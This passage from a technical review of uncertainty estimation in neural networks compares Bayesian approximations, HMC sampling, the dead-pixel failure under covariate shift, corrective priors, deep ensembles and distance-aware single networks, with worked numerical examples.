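where q is the approximate posterior. The first term is small when typical draws from q fit the labels, and the second is small when q stays near the prior. The method stores only two numbers per weight, but it loses the correlations between weights.

For example, suppose that two pixels have equal brightness in every training image, so the data constrain only the sum of their weights. Suppose also that each weight has prior N(0, 1) and the data determine the sum to within a standard deviation of 0.1. In the exact posterior, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.71, because one can rise as long as the other falls. A mean-field Gaussian can't represent this correlation, so its best fit gives each weight a standard deviation of only 0.10.

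Monte Carlo dropout is simpler. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. The Monte Carlo version leaves it on during use, runs the same input through the network several times and treats the different outputs as posterior samples. It needs no second training run or additional storage. But the samples are all thinned-out copies of one trained network, and the developer's choice of dropout rate controls much of their spread. If dropout keeps a weight's input 90% of the time, for example, the weight's contribution varies by the same proportion whether the training set has a hundred examples or a million.

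SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the parameter settings that training passes through. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training algorithm, estimates the slope of U from a small random batch of examples at each step. At a constant step size, it keeps moving around a low region of U without settling. SWAG uses the average of the settings along this path as the Gaussian's centre and their spread for its covariance. In the formula that Sørensen and colleagues give, half of the covariance is a separate variance for each weight, and the other half is a low-rank matrix computed from the last few settings, which keeps some of the correlations between weights. The Gaussian still covers only one region, and its width depends on the noise in the training algorithm as well as on the posterior.

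### Sampling

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics turns SGD into a sampler by adding noise of a particular size:

w_{k+1} = w_k − η ∇Û(w_k) + √(2η) ε_k,

where ∇Û is the slope estimated from a batch, η is the step size and ε_k is standard Gaussian noise. With η = 0.0001, the slope is multiplied by 0.0001 and the noise by about 0.014. The noise therefore keeps pushing the weights out of the minimum, while the slope keeps pulling them back. The method assumes no Gaussian shape, and a step costs about as much as a step of training. However, it is biased. The batches add noise of their own, and the method leaves out the correction that would make a sampler exact.

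Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) includes that correction. It treats w as the position of a particle on a landscape of height U(w), gives the particle a random push, and follows its motion through many small steps, computing the slope from the entire training set at each step. It then accepts the new position or keeps the old one, with a probability that corrects for the error of using finite steps. Given unlimited time, the samples follow the true posterior.

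HMC can require an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a 20-layer network. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step needed a pass through the training set. They ran three chains of 290 samples, or about 61 million passes, on 512 of Google's specialized chips. They recommended this only as a scientific tool for studying the posterior without the distortion that faster approximations can introduce.

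On held-out images from the training distribution, the resulting average had higher accuracy and a better log-likelihood than an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. The choice of prior seemed to matter little. On film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic distribution. The Bayesian network outperformed an ordinarily trained one across a wide range of prior variances.

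Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues also challenged a well-known objection to the standard posterior. Wenzel and colleagues had reported in 2020 that Bayesian networks work well only with a "cold" posterior, raised to a power above 1 so that it concentrates on its peaks. This suggested that something was wrong with the prior or the likelihood. In 2021, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues traced most of the cold posterior's advantage to data augmentation, in which the network trains on randomly altered copies of its images, and found that the advantage disappeared without it.

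Even these samples did not represent the posterior perfectly. The chains agreed well by a standard test for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but some individual weights had clearly different distributions in different chains. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) later analysed the published samples on corrupted images and found that the three chains' accuracies differed by up to 8% on some corruptions, more than accuracy varied within a chain. This suggests that each chain had explored a different part of the posterior.

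### What sampling costs in 2026

*Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) argues that sampling is no longer too slow. Current methods first train a network in the ordinary way, then start a sampler from the trained network. According to recent comparisons the paper cites, the sampling phase takes roughly as long as the initial training, whereas with older methods and software it took 10 or 100 times as long. By that estimate, the whole process still takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

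Part of the saving comes from omitting HMC's accept-or-reject step, as many current samplers do, which makes the sampling inexact. Sommer and Rügamer defend this by arguing that the step rejects most moves in high dimensions, and that too few samples or a poor starting point usually cause larger errors than omitting it. They also favour running many short chains in parallel over one long chain, because a single chain explores a complicated distribution slowly.

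A network with three hidden layers of 16 units each was used for a small regression problem, predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections. One chain of 1,000 parameter samples performed as well as 35 separately trained networks and took less time. The same work also collects results for larger image networks.

| Network and data | Parameters | Measure | Optimization-based method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
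| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Log-likelihood | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| | | Accuracy | 90% | 91% |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Log-likelihood | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| | | Accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Log-likelihood | −0.56 | −0.31 |
| | | Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.005 |

For the ResNet-18 and the vision transformer, the optimization-based method is a deep ensemble, and for the wide network it is weight averaging. Sampling improves the probabilities much more than the accuracy, so its main benefit here is better confidence estimates. The first two networks come from a study that Sommer co-wrote. These image results support the claim that sampling is now computationally practical for mid-sized networks, but none of them involve shifted data.

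Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that every prediction still requires a pass through each stored network, which can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as a single network's prediction, even with parallel hardware. A thousand samples of a ResNet-18 would also take up about 45 gigabytes. They still recommend storing the samples, since disk space is cheap, and compressing them later into a smaller set. How to compress them remains largely a research problem.

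They also admit that nobody can guarantee a sampler has converged when the network is large, and that the usual diagnostics can mislead. Samplers that use small batches are very sensitive to their settings. They consider the benefit of this kind of uncertainty unclear for open-ended text generation by language models. But they argue that sampling only needs to be better than the alternatives, which make cruder assumptions about the posterior's shape.

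### Where an accurate posterior breaks

That defence assumes that a better approximation to the posterior gives better predictions. The 2021 HMC experiments by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues produced a counterexample. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur and other corruptions at five intensities, HMC was the least robust of the methods they compared. At high intensities it did worse than even a single network trained in the ordinary way.

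*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why. On ordinary test images, the Bayesian network beat the MAP solution by over 5 percentage points. On the most heavily pixelated images, which a person could still recognize, it scored 44%, against 69% for the MAP solution. This 25-point gap is three times the largest difference between chains in the 2022 analysis, so imperfect sampling alone is unlikely to explain it.

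Their explanation starts with dead pixels, which are black, with a value of 0, in every training image. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the pixels near the corners are dead. A first-layer weight attached to one of these pixels is multiplied by 0 in every training example, so changing it alters none of the predictions on the training data, and the likelihood p(D | w) does not depend on it. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. If the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, the posterior therefore splits into one factor for this weight and another for all the other weights. The factor for this weight is the same as its prior, however many digits the network trains on.

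The MAP solution is the point of highest density, which is 0 for the usual zero-mean Gaussian prior. A posterior sample instead contains a random draw from the prior.

A hidden unit in a ReLU network outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the live pixels of a test image give one such unit a total input of −1. If corruption changes a dead pixel from 0 to 3, and the weight w on that pixel has posterior N(0, 1), the total input becomes −1 + 3w. In the MAP network w = 0, so the total stays at −1 and the unit still outputs 0.

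Across the posterior, −1 + 3w has mean −1 and standard deviation 3. It is positive whenever w exceeds 1/3, which happens 37% of the time. The average output is

E[max(0, −1 + 3w)] = 3φ(1/3) − Φ(−1/3) ≈ 1.13 − 0.37 = 0.76,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. If the dead pixel becomes 10 instead of 3, the average rises to about 3.5. The unit now responds to a pixel that has nothing to do with the digit.

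The weight on the ink feature in the linear regression also kept its prior, but this did not change the mean prediction because positive and negative weights cancelled. Here the average of −1 + 3w is still −1, but ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the errors no longer cancel and later layers receive a signal that was absent in training. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that in Bayesian linear regression the posterior average and the MAP solution always give the same mean prediction, so they are equally accurate under shift.

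Dead pixels are rare in colour photographs, but the same argument applies to any linear combination of inputs that stays constant throughout the training data. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness, their difference is always 0. Rewriting the network to take their sum and difference as inputs is a rotation, which leaves a Gaussian prior with equal variances unchanged. The difference is then a dead input, and its weight keeps its prior. For the argument to hold in a convolutional network, which applies one small filter across the whole image, the combination must be constant in every filter-sized patch.

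If this explanation is right, random noise should do more harm than shifting a digit sideways, because noise makes neighbouring pixels differ and breaks the constant combinations, while a shift leaves the patches much as they were. Bayesian networks were indeed worst on noise and did comparatively well on shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by adding noise only along the 50 directions in which the training digits vary least. The Bayesian average lost accuracy, while the MAP solution was hardly affected. When the noise was added along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

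The mechanism does not require a shift. In a very small training set, many combinations of pixels are constant by chance, but they vary in ordinary test images. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian network scored 53.4%, compared with 66.4% for the MAP solution. With 1,000, both scored about 90%.

The evidence is mixed on whether the Bayesian average's confidence fell enough to make up for its lower accuracy. For the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10-C, it had better log-likelihood and calibration than the MAP solution on average, but much worse than a deep ensemble under heavy corruption. For the larger network, its log-likelihood at the highest corruption intensity was slightly worse than that of the MAP solution.

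The posterior in this example is a correct application of Bayes' rule. The problem is the prior, which assumes that a corner pixel is as likely to matter as a central one. No training image tests that assumption, so performance on held-out digits can't show that it is wrong. This is also why the choice of prior seemed unimportant in the earlier experiments, which used inputs like the training data. When an input activates an untested direction, the prior alone determines the weights along it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tried several families of priors with heavier tails than the Gaussian, but all did badly on Gaussian noise, brightness changes and fog.

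Averaging also doesn't do worse than the MAP solution under every kind of shift. In one experiment, ten added pixels revealed the correct digit in training but not at test time. A convolutional Bayesian network scored 64%, compared with 49% for the MAP solution, although a deep ensemble scored 73%. The added pixels vary a lot in training, so the dead-pixel argument doesn't apply to them.

### Why cruder approximations escape

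Before 2021, approximate Bayesian methods were known for performing well on shifted data. The dead-pixel argument suggests that some of them did well because they approximated the posterior inaccurately, in a way that helped. A deep ensemble averages several MAP solutions, each with near-zero weights on dead inputs. Regularization shrinks those weights during training, so the values that SWAG collects for them are close to 0 and hardly vary. Monte Carlo dropout switches parts of a MAP-like network on and off, and a weight of 0 contributes nothing whether it is on or off.

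Mean-field inference avoids this failure when it ignores correlations between weights. In the example of two equal pixels, the exact posterior leaves the difference between the weights as uncertain as it was under the prior. The mean-field fit narrows both weights to a standard deviation of 0.10, which also narrows their difference. A single pixel that is always 0 creates no such correlation, so mean-field inference reproduces the prior exactly and should fail just as HMC does. A Laplace approximation over all the weights should also fail, because the curvature of U along a dead direction comes only from the prior. The last-layer version avoids the problem in the first layer by keeping that layer fixed.

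Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues compared three methods on corrupted MNIST digits with a fully connected network:

| Test digits | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

Mean-field inference is far more robust to noise than HMC, as the argument predicts. It also beats the MAP solution on brightness and stripes. Avoiding the dead-pixel problem cannot by itself explain this advantage, since the MAP solution avoids it too.

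*Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) gives further evidence that matching HMC more closely can reduce robustness. It introduces a sampler whose update rule is learned from other tasks. On CIFAR-10, the sampler's top predictions agreed with those of HMC on 94.6% of images, compared with 92.0% for a deep ensemble. Averaged over the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 79.1% for the ensemble, 75.5% for the learned sampler and 70.8% for HMC. The learned sampler nearly matched the ensemble at the mildest intensity but was 7.5 points behind at the strongest. It was better than the ensemble at detecting images from other datasets, so copying HMC more closely seems to have given it HMC's strengths as well as its weakness on corrupted images.

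These results come mostly from artificial corruptions of small images. Sørensen and colleagues tested approximate averaging on sleep recordings from other laboratories, genotypes and species, and found that it generally improved both accuracy and calibration over a single trained network. Most of their methods start from a MAP solution, which should help if the dead-pixel argument is right.

### Priors and corrections that use the inputs

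If the prior causes the problem, one can change it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed a prior called EmpCov, for "empirical covariance", on the weights of the first layer:

p(w) = N(0, αC + εI),

where C is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Along directions where the inputs vary a lot, the weights are free to be large. Along a dead direction, C contributes nothing and the prior variance is only ε. With ε = 0.0001, the dead pixel in the ReLU example would have a weight of about ±0.01. Raising that pixel to 3 would move the unit's total input from −1 by only about 0.03, and its average output would stay at 0. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

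The EmpCov prior helped a great deal with noise. For a convolutional network on MNIST, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise, and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The prior did little for fog and brightness, which raise the average value of the whole image. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of the filter's weights, so Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues designed a second prior that keeps this sum near 0. This prior helped with fog and brightness but not with Gaussian noise. Each prior thus helps with the kind of shift it was designed for. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian average with EmpCov still did worse than the MAP solution.

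EmpCov also assumes that directions in which the inputs hardly vary carry no useful information. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, point out that Zellner's g-prior (1986) instead allows larger weights along these directions, so that every direction has the same influence on the output. They suspect that EmpCov suits images, where low-variance directions are mostly uninformative, and that the g-prior suits data whose useful features have very different scales. For example, a gene variant that few patients carry hardly varies in a training set, yet it could decide a diagnosis. The training inputs alone aren't enough to tell which assumption is right.

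Wang and Aitchison also show that EmpCov is equivalent to keeping the ordinary prior and multiplying the inputs by the square root of their training covariance. In this form, the correction is part of the likelihood, and one can apply similar corrections elsewhere in the network. Their method, ShiftMatch, transforms the features of a batch of test inputs at each layer so that their means and spatial correlations match those of the training data. The transformation does not change the features of clean training images, so Wang and Aitchison could reuse the compute-intensive HMC samples from 2021 without retraining. With enough test images, ShiftMatch can completely remove some simple corruptions, such as Gaussian blur.

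At the highest intensity of CIFAR-10-C, ShiftMatch raised HMC's accuracy by 24.6 points and a deep ensemble's by 12.4, after which the two performed very similarly. HMC gained about twice as much, which fits the view that broken correlations had caused its extra losses. But the method requires a batch of similarly corrupted images, so a clinic with a single blurred photograph could not use it. It also cannot distinguish corruption from real change, so if a new hospital's lesions look different on average, matching them to the old statistics could erase part of that difference.

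Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the prior depend on the test input as well. They object that in a standard Bayesian neural network the posterior over the weights stays the same no matter how unusual a new input x* is. Their prior scores each setting w of the weights by its log-probabilities for every possible label, summed over the training inputs and x*. With two labels, this amounts to multiplying p(1 − p) across these inputs, where p is the probability that w assigns to one of the labels. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, a setting that is 99% confident about x* gets about one twenty-fifth of the prior density of one that gives both labels equal probability, other things being equal. A large weight on an untested feature tends to make predictions at x* confident, so this prior makes it less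 likely.

Computing a new posterior for every input would be far too slow. Slavutsky and Blei instead train a second network that takes a summary of the training data together with x*, and outputs a mean and a variance for each weight in the main network's final layer. They simulate shifts without collecting shifted data by training this second network on many small random resamples of the training set, whose mix of inputs differs by chance from that of the full set. They report better accuracy and calibration under shift than existing methods, and prove that such resamples can approximate shifts the training set as a whole does not show. Resampling can change how often each kind of image appears, but a pixel that is black in every training image is also black in every resample.

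## Disagreement between separately trained networks

A deep ensemble, which needs no sampler, outperformed even the most carefully sampled posterior on corrupted images. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*.

### The algorithm

1. Choose a network that outputs probabilities, and a loss that is a proper scoring rule, such as the negative log-likelihood.
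2. Make M copies with different random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train each copy separately on the full training set, with the examples in a different random order.
4. Average the predictions: p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(y | x).

Older ensembles, such as random forests, often train each member on a random resample of the data. A resample of the same size, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse, and that random initial weights and random ordering of the data made the networks differ enough without it.

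The members then stand in for posterior samples in the entropy decomposition. Suppose three networks estimate the probability that a lesion is malignant as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average probability is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.97 bit. The entropies of the three individual predictions are 0.47, 0.97 and 0.88 bit, and their average, 0.77 bit, is the aleatoric estimate. The remaining 0.20 bit comes from disagreement between the networks and is the epistemic estimate.

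For regression, each network in the ensemble predicts a mean and a variance. If three networks predict mean lesion depths of 1, 2 and 3, each with variance 0.5, the ensemble has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17, where 0.67 is the variance of the three means.

### Why random starts lead to different functions

A network's training loss has many separate low regions, called basins, and training moves downhill from its starting point. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), different starting points and batch orders reliably lead to different basins.

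Networks with different weights can make the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the function. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, describe how such symmetries give the posterior many peaks that represent the same function. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, adds that surplus weights in an oversized network create further uncertainty about the weights that doesn't affect the function. If the members of an ensemble differed only in these ways, they would never disagree.

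Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared predictions as well as weights. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 from different starts and found that the final weight vectors were almost orthogonal and that the networks often chose different labels. Snapshots from a single training run were much more alike. The researchers then showed the networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, and measured how far the predictions diverged from their average:

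| Source of the networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Snapshots from one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian around one solution | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights around one solution | 0.034 |

All the networks in the ensemble learn from the same labels, so minimizing the loss pushes them to agree on the training images. They get no labels for images of house numbers, so their predictions there can still depend on their different initial weights.

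### Adding local spread around each solution

An ensemble represents each basin by a single point. MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, introduced, fits a SWAG Gaussian in each basin instead. The approximate posterior is then

q(w) = (1/M) Σ_m N(w_m, Σ_m),

where w_m and Σ_m are the centre and covariance that SWAG estimates from run m. Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 settings from each Gaussian, so five training runs would give 100 networks to average.

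They argue that predictions differ a lot between basins and only a little within one, so a sample from a new basin usually adds more than another sample from an old one. Samples within a basin can still help, and MultiSWAG clearly beat plain ensembles on heavily blurred images. However, Sørensen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jordahn and colleagues in which the extra spread improved results on out-of-distribution data but worsened them on in-distribution data.

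### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their ensemble method non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one parameter setting is right and spreads weight over several only because the data haven't yet identified it. In their view, an ensemble combines models into a more powerful one, which can help when no single setting is right.

Wilson and Izmailov argue that deep ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging. Members of an ensemble share an architecture and a training objective, so with enough data they should converge on one hypothesis, as the posterior does. They also argue that Bayesian averaging aims for an accurate average prediction, which doesn't require faithful posterior samples. Two parameter settings that represent nearly the same function add little more to the average than one, so it makes sense to look for settings that represent different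 functions. In a small regression problem, they compared an ensemble of 50 networks with a near-exact answer from 200 HMC chains. Between clusters of data, the ensemble's uncertainty was similar to the HMC result, whereas mean-field variational inference was extremely overconfident.

The strongest objection is that nothing makes an ensemble weight its solutions by their posterior probability. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under technical conditions, the probability that a member ends at a given minimum equals the probability that it starts in the region from which training leads to that minimum. That probability depends on the starting distribution the developer chooses.

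For example, suppose training has two possible solutions, which put the probability of malignancy at 0.9 and 0.2. If 80% of random starts lead to the first solution, a large ensemble predicts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. But if the first solution has only 30% of the posterior probability, the Bayesian average is 0.41.

Wild and colleagues also built two ensembles with well-defined targets, one by adding Langevin noise to training and the other by adding both the noise and a force that pushes members apart. On eight regression datasets, neither consistently beat a plain ensemble, which they attribute to the small number of members. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima and 20 members, 16 members each settled in a minimum that no other member reached, and all three methods put the members in almost the same places.

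With so few members, the theoretical difference may hardly affect the average prediction. It matters more for interpreting disagreement, because agreement among three of five members is not a posterior probability of 60%. Sommer and Rügamer also regard ensembles as a strong baseline but a valid posterior approximation only in special cases.

### When training removes the disagreement

Young proves that disagreement can be far from the true epistemic uncertainty in either direction. The first theorem, on collapse, concerns networks that learn from many simulated tasks. Each task has its own hidden bit J, and the network receives the task's data as input and predicts a label. The theorem has three assumptions:

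- The posterior predictive is the only prediction rule that minimizes the expected loss, and the network can represent it.
- With enough training, every random start comes arbitrarily close to that rule.
- The disagreement measure is bounded and continuous, and equals zero when all members agree.

All the members then converge to the same prediction, so their disagreement goes to zero. But the true epistemic uncertainty is a property of the problem, so training the networks for longer doesn't change it.

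Young tested this on a noisy version of the two-region example, in which the data contain no information about J but the label to be predicted matches J 90% of the time. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, or ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Knowing J would reduce this to 0.325 nats, so the epistemic part is 0.368 nats. In ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

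By then the networks had nearly converged on a prediction of 50%, which is correct for anyone who doesn't know J. But the decomposition now wrongly classifies almost all the uncertainty as aleatoric. In an ensemble of true posterior samples, about half the members would predict 10% and the rest 90%.

The theorem's assumptions suit networks that learn across tasks, such as prior-fitted networks, which train on simulated datasets to make predictions for a new dataset without further training. But most deep ensembles train on one fixed dataset. If all its inputs are at X = 0, the loss doesn't determine the prediction at X = 1, so there is no unique best rule. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ordinary ensembles collapse. One could also object that each network in Young's experiment already estimates the Bayesian average, so differences between the networks measure training error and were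 never a good estimate of uncertainty about J.

### When disagreement is leftover initialization noise

The second theorem covers a linear model with more weights than examples and labels without noise. Training minimizes the squared error by following its gradient, Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is always a combination of the training inputs. Any part of the starting weights w₀ that is perpendicular to all those inputs therefore never changes. If P is the projection onto these unconstrained directions, the trained weights are

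w = P w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Only the first term differs between members. If the starting weights are drawn from N(0, α²I), the variance of the members' predictions at an input x is α²‖P x‖². The exact posterior variance under a prior N(0, τ²I) is τ²‖P x‖², so the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the exact value.

In the earlier ink example, the ink weight would keep its starting value. The posterior variance due to ink was 9, but an ensemble with α = 0.1 would give 0.09.

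Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 ensemble members, and it matched the measured variance with a median relative error of 1.9%. Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure and not the epistemic term. That conclusion seems too strong for the linear model, where the factor (α/τ)² is the same for every input, so the ensemble would still rank inputs correctly by uncertainty. But the size of the disagreement would be arbitrary, so a clinic couldn't compare it with the noise or use it to set a meaningful error bar.

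Practical ensembles violate these assumptions too. Their networks are non-linear, their labels are often noisy, and training usually stops early. Many developers also use weight decay, which penalizes large weights. In the linear model, any such penalty leaves a single best solution, so with enough training every member would set the ink weight to zero and the members would stop disagreeing. Young places practical ensembles somewhere between the cases covered by the two theorems, which don't give the size of the error for a particular network.

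### Random priors and anchoring

Drawing the starting weights from the prior, with α = τ, makes the ensemble members posterior samples in the noiseless linear model. Young credits Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) with the broader result that members become posterior samples if training also anchors them to those draws.

The linear model with noisy labels shows how anchoring works. Each member m gets its own anchor a_m from the prior N(0, τ²I) and its own label noise ε_m from N(0, σ²I), and minimizes

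‖Xw − (y + ε_m)‖²/σ² + ‖w − a_m‖²/τ².

The second term pulls each member towards its own anchor, whereas weight decay pulls them all towards zero. The minimum is

w_m = Σ[Xᵀ(y + ε_m)/σ² + a_m/τ²],

where Σ is the exact posterior covariance. Averaged over the random draws, w_m equals the posterior mean. Its covariance is Σ(XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²)Σ, and the bracket is Σ⁻¹, so this simplifies to Σ. Each member is therefore an exact posterior sample. The ink weight stays at its anchor, which restores the variance of 9.

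Randomized prior functions apply a similar idea to neural networks. Each member's output is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network. The trainable network learns to compensate for the fixed one on the training data, but training does not constrain it to do so far from that data, so the members can disagree there. The developer chooses the scale of this disagreement explicitly, but the method has been proven exact only in the linear case.

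Anchoring could also bring back the dead-pixel problem, because anchored members would keep random weights on those pixels, as HMC samples do.

### Networks that agree too much

Members of ordinary ensembles can also disagree very little. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested five-member ensembles of networks that make predictions on graphs, such as road maps and molecules. In computer vision, an ensemble typically assigns about 20% more likelihood to the test labels than a single network does. On graphs, the gain was below 1% for classification and usually about 5% for regression. The gain stayed below 3% under covariate shift, even though the errors grew.

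On one road network, the ensemble of graph networks predicted traffic speeds with a negative log-likelihood of 2.39 (lower is better). That was better than a single graph network's 2.51, but worse than the 1.37 from a constant guess that ignored location. A Bayesian version of the graph network scored 1.32, so using a graph network doesn't by itself rule out useful uncertainty estimates.

Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to the way these networks mix information between neighbouring nodes, which makes neighbours' predictions similar. If every member fits the labelled nodes and changes little from one node to the next, the members cannot differ much in between. For an exact fit, they prove that the total variance between members is at most

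(ρ − E_min)/λ.

Here ρ bounds the expected roughness of a member's predictions, measured by squared differences between neighbouring nodes. E_min is the least roughness possible for predictions that fit the labels, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the labelled ones. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and their agreement partly reflected the architecture rather than the amount of evidence.

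Larger networks may also agree more with each other. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divided 24 image networks into groups and compared the groups' average predictions. Disagreement between groups shrank as the groups grew, because averaging reduces variance. For example, if single members have a variance of 0.06, averages of six independent members have a variance of 0.01. The members within each group still disagreed. Kirsch suggests that a wide network might similarly average many smaller networks within itself.

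In ten-member ensembles trained on handwritten digits, widening the networks reduced disagreement on both digits and clothing images, while accuracy stayed about the same. The ensembles still became slightly better at distinguishing clothing from digits, because detection depends on which images produce more disagreement, not on the absolute amount. Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath found that detection became significantly worse for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

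Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network, and they disagreed with each other nearly as much as the members of a separately trained ensemble. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis because the extraction procedure rewarded differences between the smaller networks. Kirsch accepts that other explanations are possible. A further argument, that infinitely wide networks all reach the same function regardless of initialization, is hard to reconcile with Young's second theorem. In the theory that Kirsch cites, such networks train like linear models, in which initial differences persist away from the training data unless the developer scales them down to zero.

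### What an ensemble costs

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as one network, although its members can train and run in parallel. It also takes five times the storage, which for a ResNet-18 is about 225 megabytes instead of 45. Wilson and Izmailov count no added training time for MultiSWAG, but with 20 samples from each of five Gaussians, every prediction takes 100 passes. They also propose MultiSWA, which keeps only the centre of each Gaussian. It needs the same resources as a plain ensemble and performed better on blurred images.

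Vieira and colleagues doubt that ensembles of graph networks are worth the extra computation. The best single network sometimes performed almost as well as the whole ensemble, so they suggest training several and keeping the one that performs best on validation data. Training would still take several times as much computation as for a single network, but each prediction would take only one pass.

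## Estimating uncertainty with a single network

Training and running five networks takes too much computation for some applications, and averaging cannot correct a fault that all the networks share. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that an ensemble makes confident predictions far from the training data if all its members do. They instead change the design of one network, so that each prediction takes a single pass.

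### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that an ordinary ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident in one class as its input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions. Within each region the same hidden units are active, so the output is a linear function plus a constant. Now multiply an input x by a growing number t. The path is a straight line, so it can't leave a convex region and come back, and after finitely many crossings it stays in one region for good. From there on, each logit (the score that the final softmax step turns into a probability) changes linearly with t. With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters, and

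p(malignant) = 1/(1 + e^−(at + b)).

Suppose a = 0.5 and b = −1. The probability of malignancy is 50% at t = 2, 73% at t = 4, 98% at t = 10 and 99.99% at t = 20. If a were negative, the probability that the lesion is benign would approach 100% instead as t grows. Temperature scaling, a common way to soften a classifier's probabilities, divides the logits by a constant. Dividing by 5 lowers the probability of malignancy at t = 20 to 86%, but it still reaches 99.99% at t = 100.

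Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until trained networks were 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs. But when they forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, ordinary networks were still over 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

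They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise and on the most misleading images near it. This reduced CIFAR-10 networks' average confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26%. But average confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs of other objects resemble the training photographs.

### What the prediction should be instead

Liu and colleagues treat the problem as a worst case. If nothing is known about the labels outside the training domain, the prediction with the smallest worst-case Brier score or logarithmic loss gives all K labels equal probability. The best overall prediction is then a mixture:

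p(y | x) = P(in domain) × p_model(y | x) + P(out of domain) × 1/K.

If a lesion classifier outputs 99% malignant for a photograph with a 20% chance of being in its domain, it should therefore lower that to about 60%. Liu and colleagues concede that this rule is conservative. Even if the training set contains no pickup trucks, "truck" is a better guess for one than "frog".

The formula requires an estimate of whether an input is in the domain, so the goal is for a model's uncertainty to rise with the input's distance from the training data. Distance between pixels is a poor guide, because moving a camera slightly changes almost every pixel without changing the lesion. Most methods therefore measure distance between features, the numbers the network computes just before its final layer.

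### Distance and density in feature space

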